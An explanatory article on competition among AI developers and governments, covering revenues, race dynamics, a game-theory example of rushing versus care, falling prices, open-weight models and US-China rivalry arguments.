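# Competition between governments and companies to lead in AI: when it helps and when it harms

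## What companies and governments are competing for

Competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by companies and governments to build, use and control the most capable AI systems before their rivals do. Politicians and journalists usually call it a race, although there is no agreed definition of winning. Much of the worry concerns the race dynamic, in which each competitor speeds up or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. Competition has brought lower prices and new products. It may also lead developers to release systems they do not yet know how to control, which would harm many people who took no part in the competition.

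### The competitors and their prizes

Frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, compete first of all for revenue. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' models. Over the same months, OpenAI recovered with new models and steep price cuts. One quarter is limited evidence, but it suggests that customers move quickly to whichever model is better or cheaper, so a lead brings in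 a lot of money but may not last long.

Investors have made this prize hard for companies to give up. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) points out that developers must earn a profit on that money, which means outpacing competitors. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports from the company's October 2026 stock-market filing that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A slow year would therefore be very expensive. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier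 models. Mowshowitz thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can hand AI research over to AI systems.

Talent is both a prize in this competition and a means of winning the other prizes. A leading company can offer researchers the best models, the most compute and shares that may rise in price, so winning the other prizes also helps it recruit.

Governments want other things. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the US research organization RAND, follows earlier writers in dividing the national contest into five:

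- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can
- adopting AI throughout the economy
- dominating the worldwide market for AI systems and infrastructure
- putting AI to military and intelligence use
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety, in which competitors who each fear being undercut keep lowering their standards

A country can do well in one of these and badly in another, and they differ in how far one side's gain is the other's loss. Military advantage is the clearest case of gaining at a rival's expense. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites a test in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, matched the speed of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. In February 2026 the same system helped US planners select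 over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Such speed is most useful while the enemy lacks it. Economic growth is less exclusive, since a hospital in one country usually loses nothing when hospitals elsewhere adopt the same tools. Influence over standards falls in between, because everyone gains from common technical rules but each government would like the rules to suit its own companies. For that reason *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, separate from capability races.

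Späth thinks that only the United States and China can hope to lead across the board, and that for them the prize does go to the winner. President Donald Trump agrees. In a post that Mills quoted in September 2026, he wrote: "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Other states cannot secure every layer of the AI supply chain, however much they spend. Späth advises them to choose carefully whom they depend on and to bargain over the terms, which he calls managed dependency. Bargaining is worthwhile because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run, have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months.

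### Why the leader gains most while an accident can harm everyone

First-mover advantage is the extra gain from reaching a goal before rivals rather than after them. In AI it has several sources. The best model attracts customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next one. Early suppliers can set standards that later ones must adapt to. If AI systems take over much of AI research, a small lead might grow over time instead of shrinking as it once would have.

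The size of the advantage is in dispute. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) assumes that the second to reach AGI gets approximately nothing, because the first would dominate it militarily and economically. Jackson expects the benefits to build up over years and doubts that the winner could keep them to itself for long. The record of open-weight models so far supports Jackson's view, but those models are much weaker than the system Tan has in mind.

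Losses, by contrast, can fall on competitors and bystanders alike, whoever causes them. The mildest of these shared risks is commercial. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a serious incident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models had no part in it (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The filing also covers catastrophic and existential risks to humanity. The company admitted that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Victims would bear any losses beyond what insurers and a bankrupt developer could pay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*,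 objected that the company had told investors at length about their own exposure but told everyone else very little.

Countries with little AI of their own could end up worst off. In Jackson's two most pessimistic scenarios, damage spreads between firms and across borders, and a country that barely uses AI is harmed by other people's accidents without any benefits to offset the harm.

Developers may care about harm to outsiders. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The duty does not specify how much weight each of these gets, and competitors without such a duty may give less weight to outsiders.

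### Hurrying to be first and waiting to learn

The gains that go to the leader give a competitor reason to hurry and pre-empt its rivals, while the losses that would fall on everyone give it reason to slow down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

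It also has reason to wait and let others make the mistakes. Economists who study irreversible investments have long held that uncertainty makes delay valuable, and Tan cites work on research races in which rivals all hold back until the uncertainty clears. Jackson applies the idea to AI, arguing that latecomers can watch early adopters fail, buy a more mature technology and avoid paying for its development. He describes a hypothetical runner-up that starts late, has AI accident costs 5% lower than the winner's, and eventually overtakes it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and accident costs of 90, a net gain of 10. The runner-up has the same benefits but accident costs of 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. If it starts three years late, it begins 30 behind and catches up just under seven years after starting.

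Waiting is worthwhile only if the leader's accidents mostly harm the leader and latecomers can still get the technology. Tan argues that AGI would meet neither condition, because a disaster would be global and the winner would take everything, leaving nothing for those who waited. The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a bank or a mid-sized state deciding when to adopt AI than for a developer that thinks it is a few months from a decisive lead.

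### A worked example

The size of a shared loss can change what a sensible competitor does, as a small calculation shows. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which the winner collects only if no disaster occurs. The probability of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one rushes and 14% if both rush. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. If a disaster occurs, each developer loses L, whichever of them caused it.

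Each developer's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of disaster times L:

- Both careful, each gets: 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02L = 49 − 0.02L
- A lone rusher gets: 0.90 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.10L = 72 − 0.10L
- Its careful rival gets: 0.90 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.10L = 18 − 0.10L
- Both rush, each gets: 0.86 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.14L = 43 − 0.14L

| Loss in a disaster (L) | Both careful | Lone rusher | Its careful rival | Both rush |
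|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 | 52 | −2 | 15 |
| 400 | 41 | 32 | −22 | −13 |
| 700 | 35 | 2 | −52 | −55 |

When L is 200, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 52 instead of 45 if the rival is careful, and 15 instead of −2 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 15 each, although they would have gotten 45 each if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a thought experiment about two captured partners in crime, each of whom can betray the other in the hope of going free. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces the dilemma to the organization's own work in the 1950s. Bystanders fare worse than the developers, because their risk of disaster rises from 2% to 14% and they have no share in the prize.

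With L at 400, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival is careful, care brings 41 and rushing brings 32. If the rival rushes, care brings −22 and rushing brings −13. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers care if the other is careful and rushes only if it expects the other to rush. A developer should therefore be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above one half. That threshold rises to about 93% with L at 300 and falls to 4% with L at 600.

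When L is 700, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Care gives a payoff of 35 and rushing gives 2 if the rival is careful, while the payoffs are −52 and −55 if the rival rushes. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 287.5 and an assurance game when L is between 287.5 and 625. Above 625, care is always the better choice. According to Tan, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) likewise found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the cost of the risk exceeds the first-mover advantage, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found three similar ranges in a formal model of two firms that can change speed at any time.

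Shrinking the first-mover advantage can discourage rushing, just as enlarging the loss can. If L stays at 200 but the lone rusher wins only 70% of the time, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. At 60%, each developer does best by taking care, whatever its rival does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, including low advantage and shared downside. The other three are high trust, shared upside and low exposure, which here means that a careful developer loses little if its rival rushes.

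Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race already under way. In his model, the loss from a catastrophe is the same for leader and follower, so it cancels out when each compares deploying with waiting. The example gives the same result if a developer's own care doesn't change the danger. Suppose the rival is certain to rush and the chance of disaster is 14% whatever the developer does. Care is then worth 17.2 − 0.14L and rushing 43 − 0.14L, so rushing is better by 25.8 however large the loss L from disaster. Whether restraint makes sense for a developer therefore depends largely on whether it lowers the total risk or only changes who causes the accident.

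The example also leaves out any value in getting the prize sooner. With L at 200, both developers would prefer mutual rushing to mutual care if rushing raised the prize above about 170. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts with similar payoffs, in which two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each. Mutual care is better in that game only if the risk that unsafe players can build up exceeds about 13%.

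Writers disagree about which game-theory model describes competition in AI. *GT-HarmBench* classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma framing, which it identifies as a central tenet of the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states seeking superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, face a trust dilemma.

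Competitors' own statements are a poor guide to whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company will not act alone to limit how fast its most capable models improve so that safety work can keep up, and it wants the whole industry to act together. A developer could take that position in either game, because in both, developers do better if they are all careful than if they all rush.

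The main views of AI competition differ on points that are assumed in the example. One is whether developers really cut safety work when rivals press them, since the rise from 2% to 14% depends on their doing so. Another is whether competitors copy a rival's caution or exploit it. The views also differ on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. Verification matters because a developer that cannot check can only guess what its rival will do.

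## The case that competition brings benefits sooner and spreads power

The most favorable view of AI competition is that it gets useful technology to people sooner and stops any one company or government from controlling it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that large companies and start-ups should be free to build AI as fast as they can, with open-source AI competing against both. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, introduces the company's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by comparing today's contest over AI with one company's earlier attempt to control how people reached the web. While Andreessen's case is largely about speed, Krikorian's concern is ownership, so his argument could be right even if AI developed slowly.

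### Lower prices and better products

A developer with a clear lead can charge a premium. Once a rival offers similar quality, customers can switch, so the leader has to cut its price or release something better, and the rival then has to do the same.

This cycle has been quick in AI. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied businesses that pay for AI by the token, a small piece of text, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. During 2025, the number of available models rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organizations creating them rose from 43 to 85. A leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier. However, OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and even firms that use several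 models usually do more than 90% of their work on one.

Rivals' models have also become close in quality. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes between models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google and, in fourth place, OpenAI with 1,481. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point gap means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time. Companies whose models are this close in quality have to compete on cost and reliability.

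The lowest cost of getting an AI model to a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

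The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies may explain part of the fall. If so, competition for customers may be the reason for the subsidies, but they may not last.

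An open-weight rival can lower prices even for people who never use it. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers who value AI least switch to the cheap open alternative, while those who value it most stay with the premium product. The proprietary company's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence yet handled under 30% of tokens, evidently because buyers care about differences that the tests don't measure.

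### How much of the price fall comes from competition

AI prices would have fallen somewhat even without much competition, because chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of technical progress and competition using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. Any company with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attributed most of the fall in open-weight prices to technical progress. They treated any faster fall in prices across all models as a possible effect of competition.

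Their estimates for the cheapest models at each level of performance imply the following yearly reductions. The causes multiply together to give the total.

| Cause | Science test (GPQA Diamond) | Math test (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More efficient algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder, including competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

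On a logarithmic scale, which suits causes whose effects multiply, the remainder accounts for about 9% of the fall on the science test and 37% on the math test. Both figures are very uncertain. On the math test, the 90% confidence interval is 5.3 to 25.9 for all models and 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight ones. These intervals overlap, so the true remainder could be zero.

The method could also understate or overstate the effect of competition. Companies hosting open-weight models compete with one another, and their number rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, so competition may have lowered those prices too. Closed developers may have efficient methods that open ones lack, which would make competition look more important than it was. Technical progress was probably the larger direct cause of cheaper AI, although companies did some of the research behind it because they had rivals.

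### More teams trying more approaches

Several independent teams can explore more ideas than one team can. Suppose that four approaches to a problem each have an independent 20% chance of working. One team trying one approach has a 20% chance of success, but if four teams each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If all four copy the same idea, their chance stays at 20% and they spend four times as much as one team would. The race for a COVID-19 vaccine benefited from teams trying different approaches.

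In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best models but reportedly cost less and used less advanced chips. In *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Burcu Kilic took R1 as proof that newcomers could still innovate on an uneven playing field.

Customers' varied needs also leave room for different approaches. Demirer and colleagues found that no model was the favorite for every use. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who wanted translation or role-play chose much less capable ones. It is harder to tell how much variety there is at the frontier, because developers with nearly equal ratings may have reached similar performance in different ways or may be copying each other.

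### When more competition stops helping innovation

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter thought that firms innovate to earn monopoly profits, which competition erodes. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a firm in a competitive market would, because the product replaces one the monopolist already profits from.

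*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph. The study covered 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins meaning more competition. Innovation peaked at an average margin of about 5% of sales. The same shape appeared when the study looked at changes in competition caused by privatizations, the European single market and antitrust rulings, which had little to do with how innovative an industry was.

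In Aghion and colleagues' explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the firms are. When two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with little profit, so each has a strong reason to get ahead (the escape-competition effect). A firm that is behind has less reason to try, because catching up would only bring it into the same low-profit competition (the Schumpeterian effect). As competition increases, one of two level firms gets ahead sooner, and firms that are behind take longer to catch up. The industry therefore spends more of its time with one firm behind, and eventually further competition discourages more effort than it encourages.

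In their mathematical model, π is the leader's profit and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying alone. Competition, Δ, runs from 0.5, when level firms collude fully, to 1, when they compete away all their profits. Each level firm innovates at a rate n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h, which rises with Δ. A laggard innovates at a rate of √(h² + n² + 2π) − h − n, which falls as n rises. With invented values of 0.5 for π and 0.3 for h, the results are:

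| Competition (Δ) | Rate of each level firm | Rate of a laggard | Share of time the firms are level | Total advances, including copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.804 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.790 |

Total innovation peaks in the middle row, though with these values it changes by only about 2%.

Frontier AI developers are nearly level with one another, and competition should encourage innovation most when rivals are that close. Rivals also copy one another quickly, and in the economic model, easier copying means that innovation peaks at a higher level of competition. But developers need enormous investment, and investors might stop paying for the next AI model if rivals could match it within weeks. British patents from before 1995 are weak evidence of how close AI is to that point. Patent counts also don't account for any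 harm that inventions do.

### A choice of suppliers as a check on power

If one company sold the only capable AI, it could raise prices, refuse customers it disliked or influence what millions of people read. A government that controlled the company could do the same. If several companies sell capable AI, customers can go elsewhere. Open-weight models protect them further, because a developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

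Open models can also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Kilic expects the future of AI to be "multi-model and multinational" if governments invest in their own research and local companies.

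How well this check works depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

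These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot obtain in advance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A delay of a few months matters little to a school or small business, but it would matter far more if AI took over AI research and small leads began to grow.

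Suppliers are also less independent than one would expect from their number. Kilic warns that a few large companies control most of the compute, training data and cloud services. Amazon, for instance, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with chips and computing power. Mozilla examined 16 notable open model releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. People can run and modify these models but cannot rebuild them, so they still depend on the original developer for the next version.

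### The cost of waiting

If AI will save lives and raise incomes, slowing it down also does harm. Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown would lead to preventable deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths.

A delay could still be worthwhile if it made a catastrophe less likely. Dividing the lives lost in a year's delay by the lives lost in the catastrophe gives the reduction in probability at which the two are equal:

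| Deaths AI would prevent each year | If a catastrophe would kill 100 million | If it would kill 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 6 percentage points | 0.075 percentage points |
| 30 million | 30 percentage points | 0.375 percentage points |

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it would kill nearly everyone, the delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than half a percentage point. The delay would have to lower the risk a great deal to be worthwhile for a disaster that killed 100 million. The table counts only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted people who might live in the future, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

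The result is similar for income. If AI would add one percentage point to yearly growth, a year's delay would leave incomes about 1% lower in every later year. To make up for that, the delay would have to make a catastrophe that ended all income about one percentage point less likely.

Fudenberg and Koh derive a rule of this kind for companies' profits. In their model, two equally advanced firms can either race or let capabilities advance only as fast as safety does. Both earn more by pacing themselves if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is greater than the profit growth they give up. If profits would grow by 10% a year with racing and 6% with pacing, pacing is more profitable once the risk exceeds 4% a year. The rule leaves out the benefits customers would have to wait for and the harm a disaster would do to anyone other than the firms.

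A pause by one developer may delay the benefits to the public much less than a pause by all of them. If its closest rival is three months behind and keeps going, the public waits about three months for the same capability, however long the pause lasts. For the same reason, the pause may do little to reduce the danger. People disagree most about how much safer a year's delay would make AI. Someone who thinks that safety researchers can learn little until they have more advanced models to study may expect a delay to reduce the risk by almost nothing. On that assumption, any delay postpones the benefits without making AI meaningfully safer.

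### Whether faster release means wider benefit

New models can arrive quickly without helping many people. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models used much more computation. They warn that access to the best AI could become concentrated among people and organizations with large budgets. Demirer and colleagues found that customers mostly used models well below the frontier, and that for many tasks the better models did not seem worth the higher price.

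People also need applications built on the models. Demirer and colleagues later wrote, in a passage quoted by the German newsletter *KI ist anders*, that in all but a few industries these applications "remain in their infancy." A hospital that takes five years to change its procedures gains little from getting a new model six months sooner.

AI is reaching more people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use had more than doubled. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, open models that run on a personal computer are a year or less behind the most advanced models. Competition seems to help most people by making last year's AI cheap, and it could keep doing so for some time even if the most advanced models improved more slowly. A long slowdown would eventually hold back the cheaper models too, since they follow the expensive ones.

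### Spreading the power to do harm

Cheap, widely available AI is also available to criminals. Software developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 report of a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The company behind a closed model can refuse such requests or ban the customer, but a developer has no such control over an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

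In cybersecurity, Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models. Defenders can use the closed models during that time to find and repair flaws. A shorter lag would make open models stronger competitors, but it would leave defenders less time.

Publishing dangerous models may not be necessary to keep prices low. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that closed models also get cheaper at any given level of performance, which makes open ones less of a threat to them. Several competing closed suppliers might therefore provide much of the price benefit while keeping the most dangerous capabilities under some control. But customers would lose access to a model that no company could withdraw. Whoever decided which models were too dangerous to publish would also gain power over everyone's access, and critics of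 a slowdown already suspect that such rules would protect the companies now in the lead.

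## The case for beating a rival country, and the reply that there is no such race

Many officials in Washington think the point of AI competition is to keep the United States ahead of China. They see cheap Chinese open-weight models, which customers welcome, as a sign that the lead is shrinking. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares the contest to the space race and says the United States and its allies must win. Some Democrats agree. Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. Critics reply that the rewards of winning are smaller and briefer than officials think, and that talk of a race may provoke one.

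### The argument for winning

The argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI will give whoever controls it decisive military or economic power.
- A rival will build it whatever one's own country does.
- The rival's lead would be worse than the extra risk of accidents that comes from hurrying.
- Going faster will keep one's own country ahead.

Supporters disagree about how much power AI would bring. The White House expects the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected much more, writing in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, explain the reasoning. Large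 numbers of AI systems could do most of the work people do now, including scientific research. The country that controlled them would soon have a far stronger economy and better technology, which it could turn into military superiority. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." In June he had called a Chinese lead the biggest risk from AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment,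 which means AI systems that don't reliably do what people intend.

### How supporters differ on safety rules and chips

Not everyone who wants the United States to stay ahead wants it to go as fast as possible. Under the White House plan, federal agencies would find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and consider limiting AI funding for states with burdensome laws. But the government would also work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The plan would keep advanced chips from adversaries while selling American chips and models to allies.

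Bessent insists more on speed than on isolating China. In November 2026, he described a dialogue in which the United States and China would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, without committing to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, a rare exception to its export controls. President Trump seems to see little need for rules. Chitwood (2026), in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*, quotes him saying the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president".

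Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly for safety. He argued that a country could use some of its lead to solve safety problems only if it was comfortably ahead. He therefore wanted developers to guard their secrets much better.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to combine staying ahead with slowing down. In 2017, he warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes" (The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*). By late 2024, he was arguing that democracies should reach powerful AI before autocracies, partly by restricting autocracies' access to chips and chipmaking machines. In September 2026, he called for developers to pace their work on their most capable models (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026).

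These positions are compatible if the lead comes mostly from holding the rival back. With better security and tighter chip controls, a leader might be able to slow down for six months and still be ahead. If the lead depends entirely on working faster than the rival, any pause uses it up.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

One argument for speed is that rapid progress would shorten the dangerous period before AGI arrives, no matter who wins. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, includes two chapters that reach opposite conclusions about this argument. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous because governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are or what they intend. They may assume the worst and strike before a rival gets stronger. She compares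 this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Kreps also expects AGI to help governments understand one another. It could simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and warn leaders how a rival might interpret them. Governments and companies could build separate simulation systems but agree on how to test them, which would give diplomats some shared forecasts.

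Kreps's argument assumes that each side can see the other's test results, computing power or energy use, though not its code. She concedes that this openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the opposing chapter that AI is dangerous because of its speed. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop deterrence, hotlines and arms control, but AI could change the military balance within weeks or months. Automated weapons might escalate a fight before any leader understood it, and a government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first.

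They disagree about whether acceleration would shorten the dangerous period by more than it raises the danger in each year, as Kreps's case requires. Suppose that period carries a 2% risk of war each year. Over ten years, the total risk is about 18%, and shortening the period to five years cuts it to just under 10%. But if the faster pace doubles the yearly risk to 4%, the total over five years is again about 18%.

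Events have moved closer to Brundage's timetable than to Kreps's. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Curi and colleagues reported that by September 2026 some of OpenAI's leaders were publicly speaking of AGI's arrival. Rapid progress has brought some of the contact between governments that Kreps hoped for, but it hasn't removed the uncertainty. That September, OpenAI also revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than its best public one, which rivals had no reliable way to know beforehand.

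### How decisive the advantage would be

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI has no finish line. The space race ended when astronauts reached the moon, but countries will keep improving their AI indefinitely. New weapons have historically given one side an advantage only until others acquired them. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think that officials who want this kind of victory should say so openly.

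Even a large lead might not be enough for conquest. The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could find and destroy all of a major power's nuclear weapons at once. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep control systems off computer networks. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. A country with a much stronger economy and army still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

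*Against racing to AGI* adds that a decisive advantage may require being many steps ahead. If AI capabilities had numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having many weapons, which take time to manufacture. So a country could reach AGI first and still gain little military advantage over a close rival.

The most serious objection to these doubts is that small leads may grow once AI does most AI research. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns on research usually diminish, that hardware and electricity would limit the process, and that a rival would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country gains an advantage.

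A mistaken belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage could also start a war. The Cairo Review gives the example of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. If China's leaders thought that US companies were using those chips to approach AGI, they might act against Taiwan when they otherwise would not. Officials who say that the winner will dominate the world give the likely loser a reason to stop the leading country by force.

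### Whether going faster keeps a country ahead

Rivals can often copy an advance for much less than it cost to make. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but rivals could see from the release that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often leads competitors to speed up too.

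Companies can also learn from a rival's model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies could also steal a model outright. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale in 2025. Level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government.

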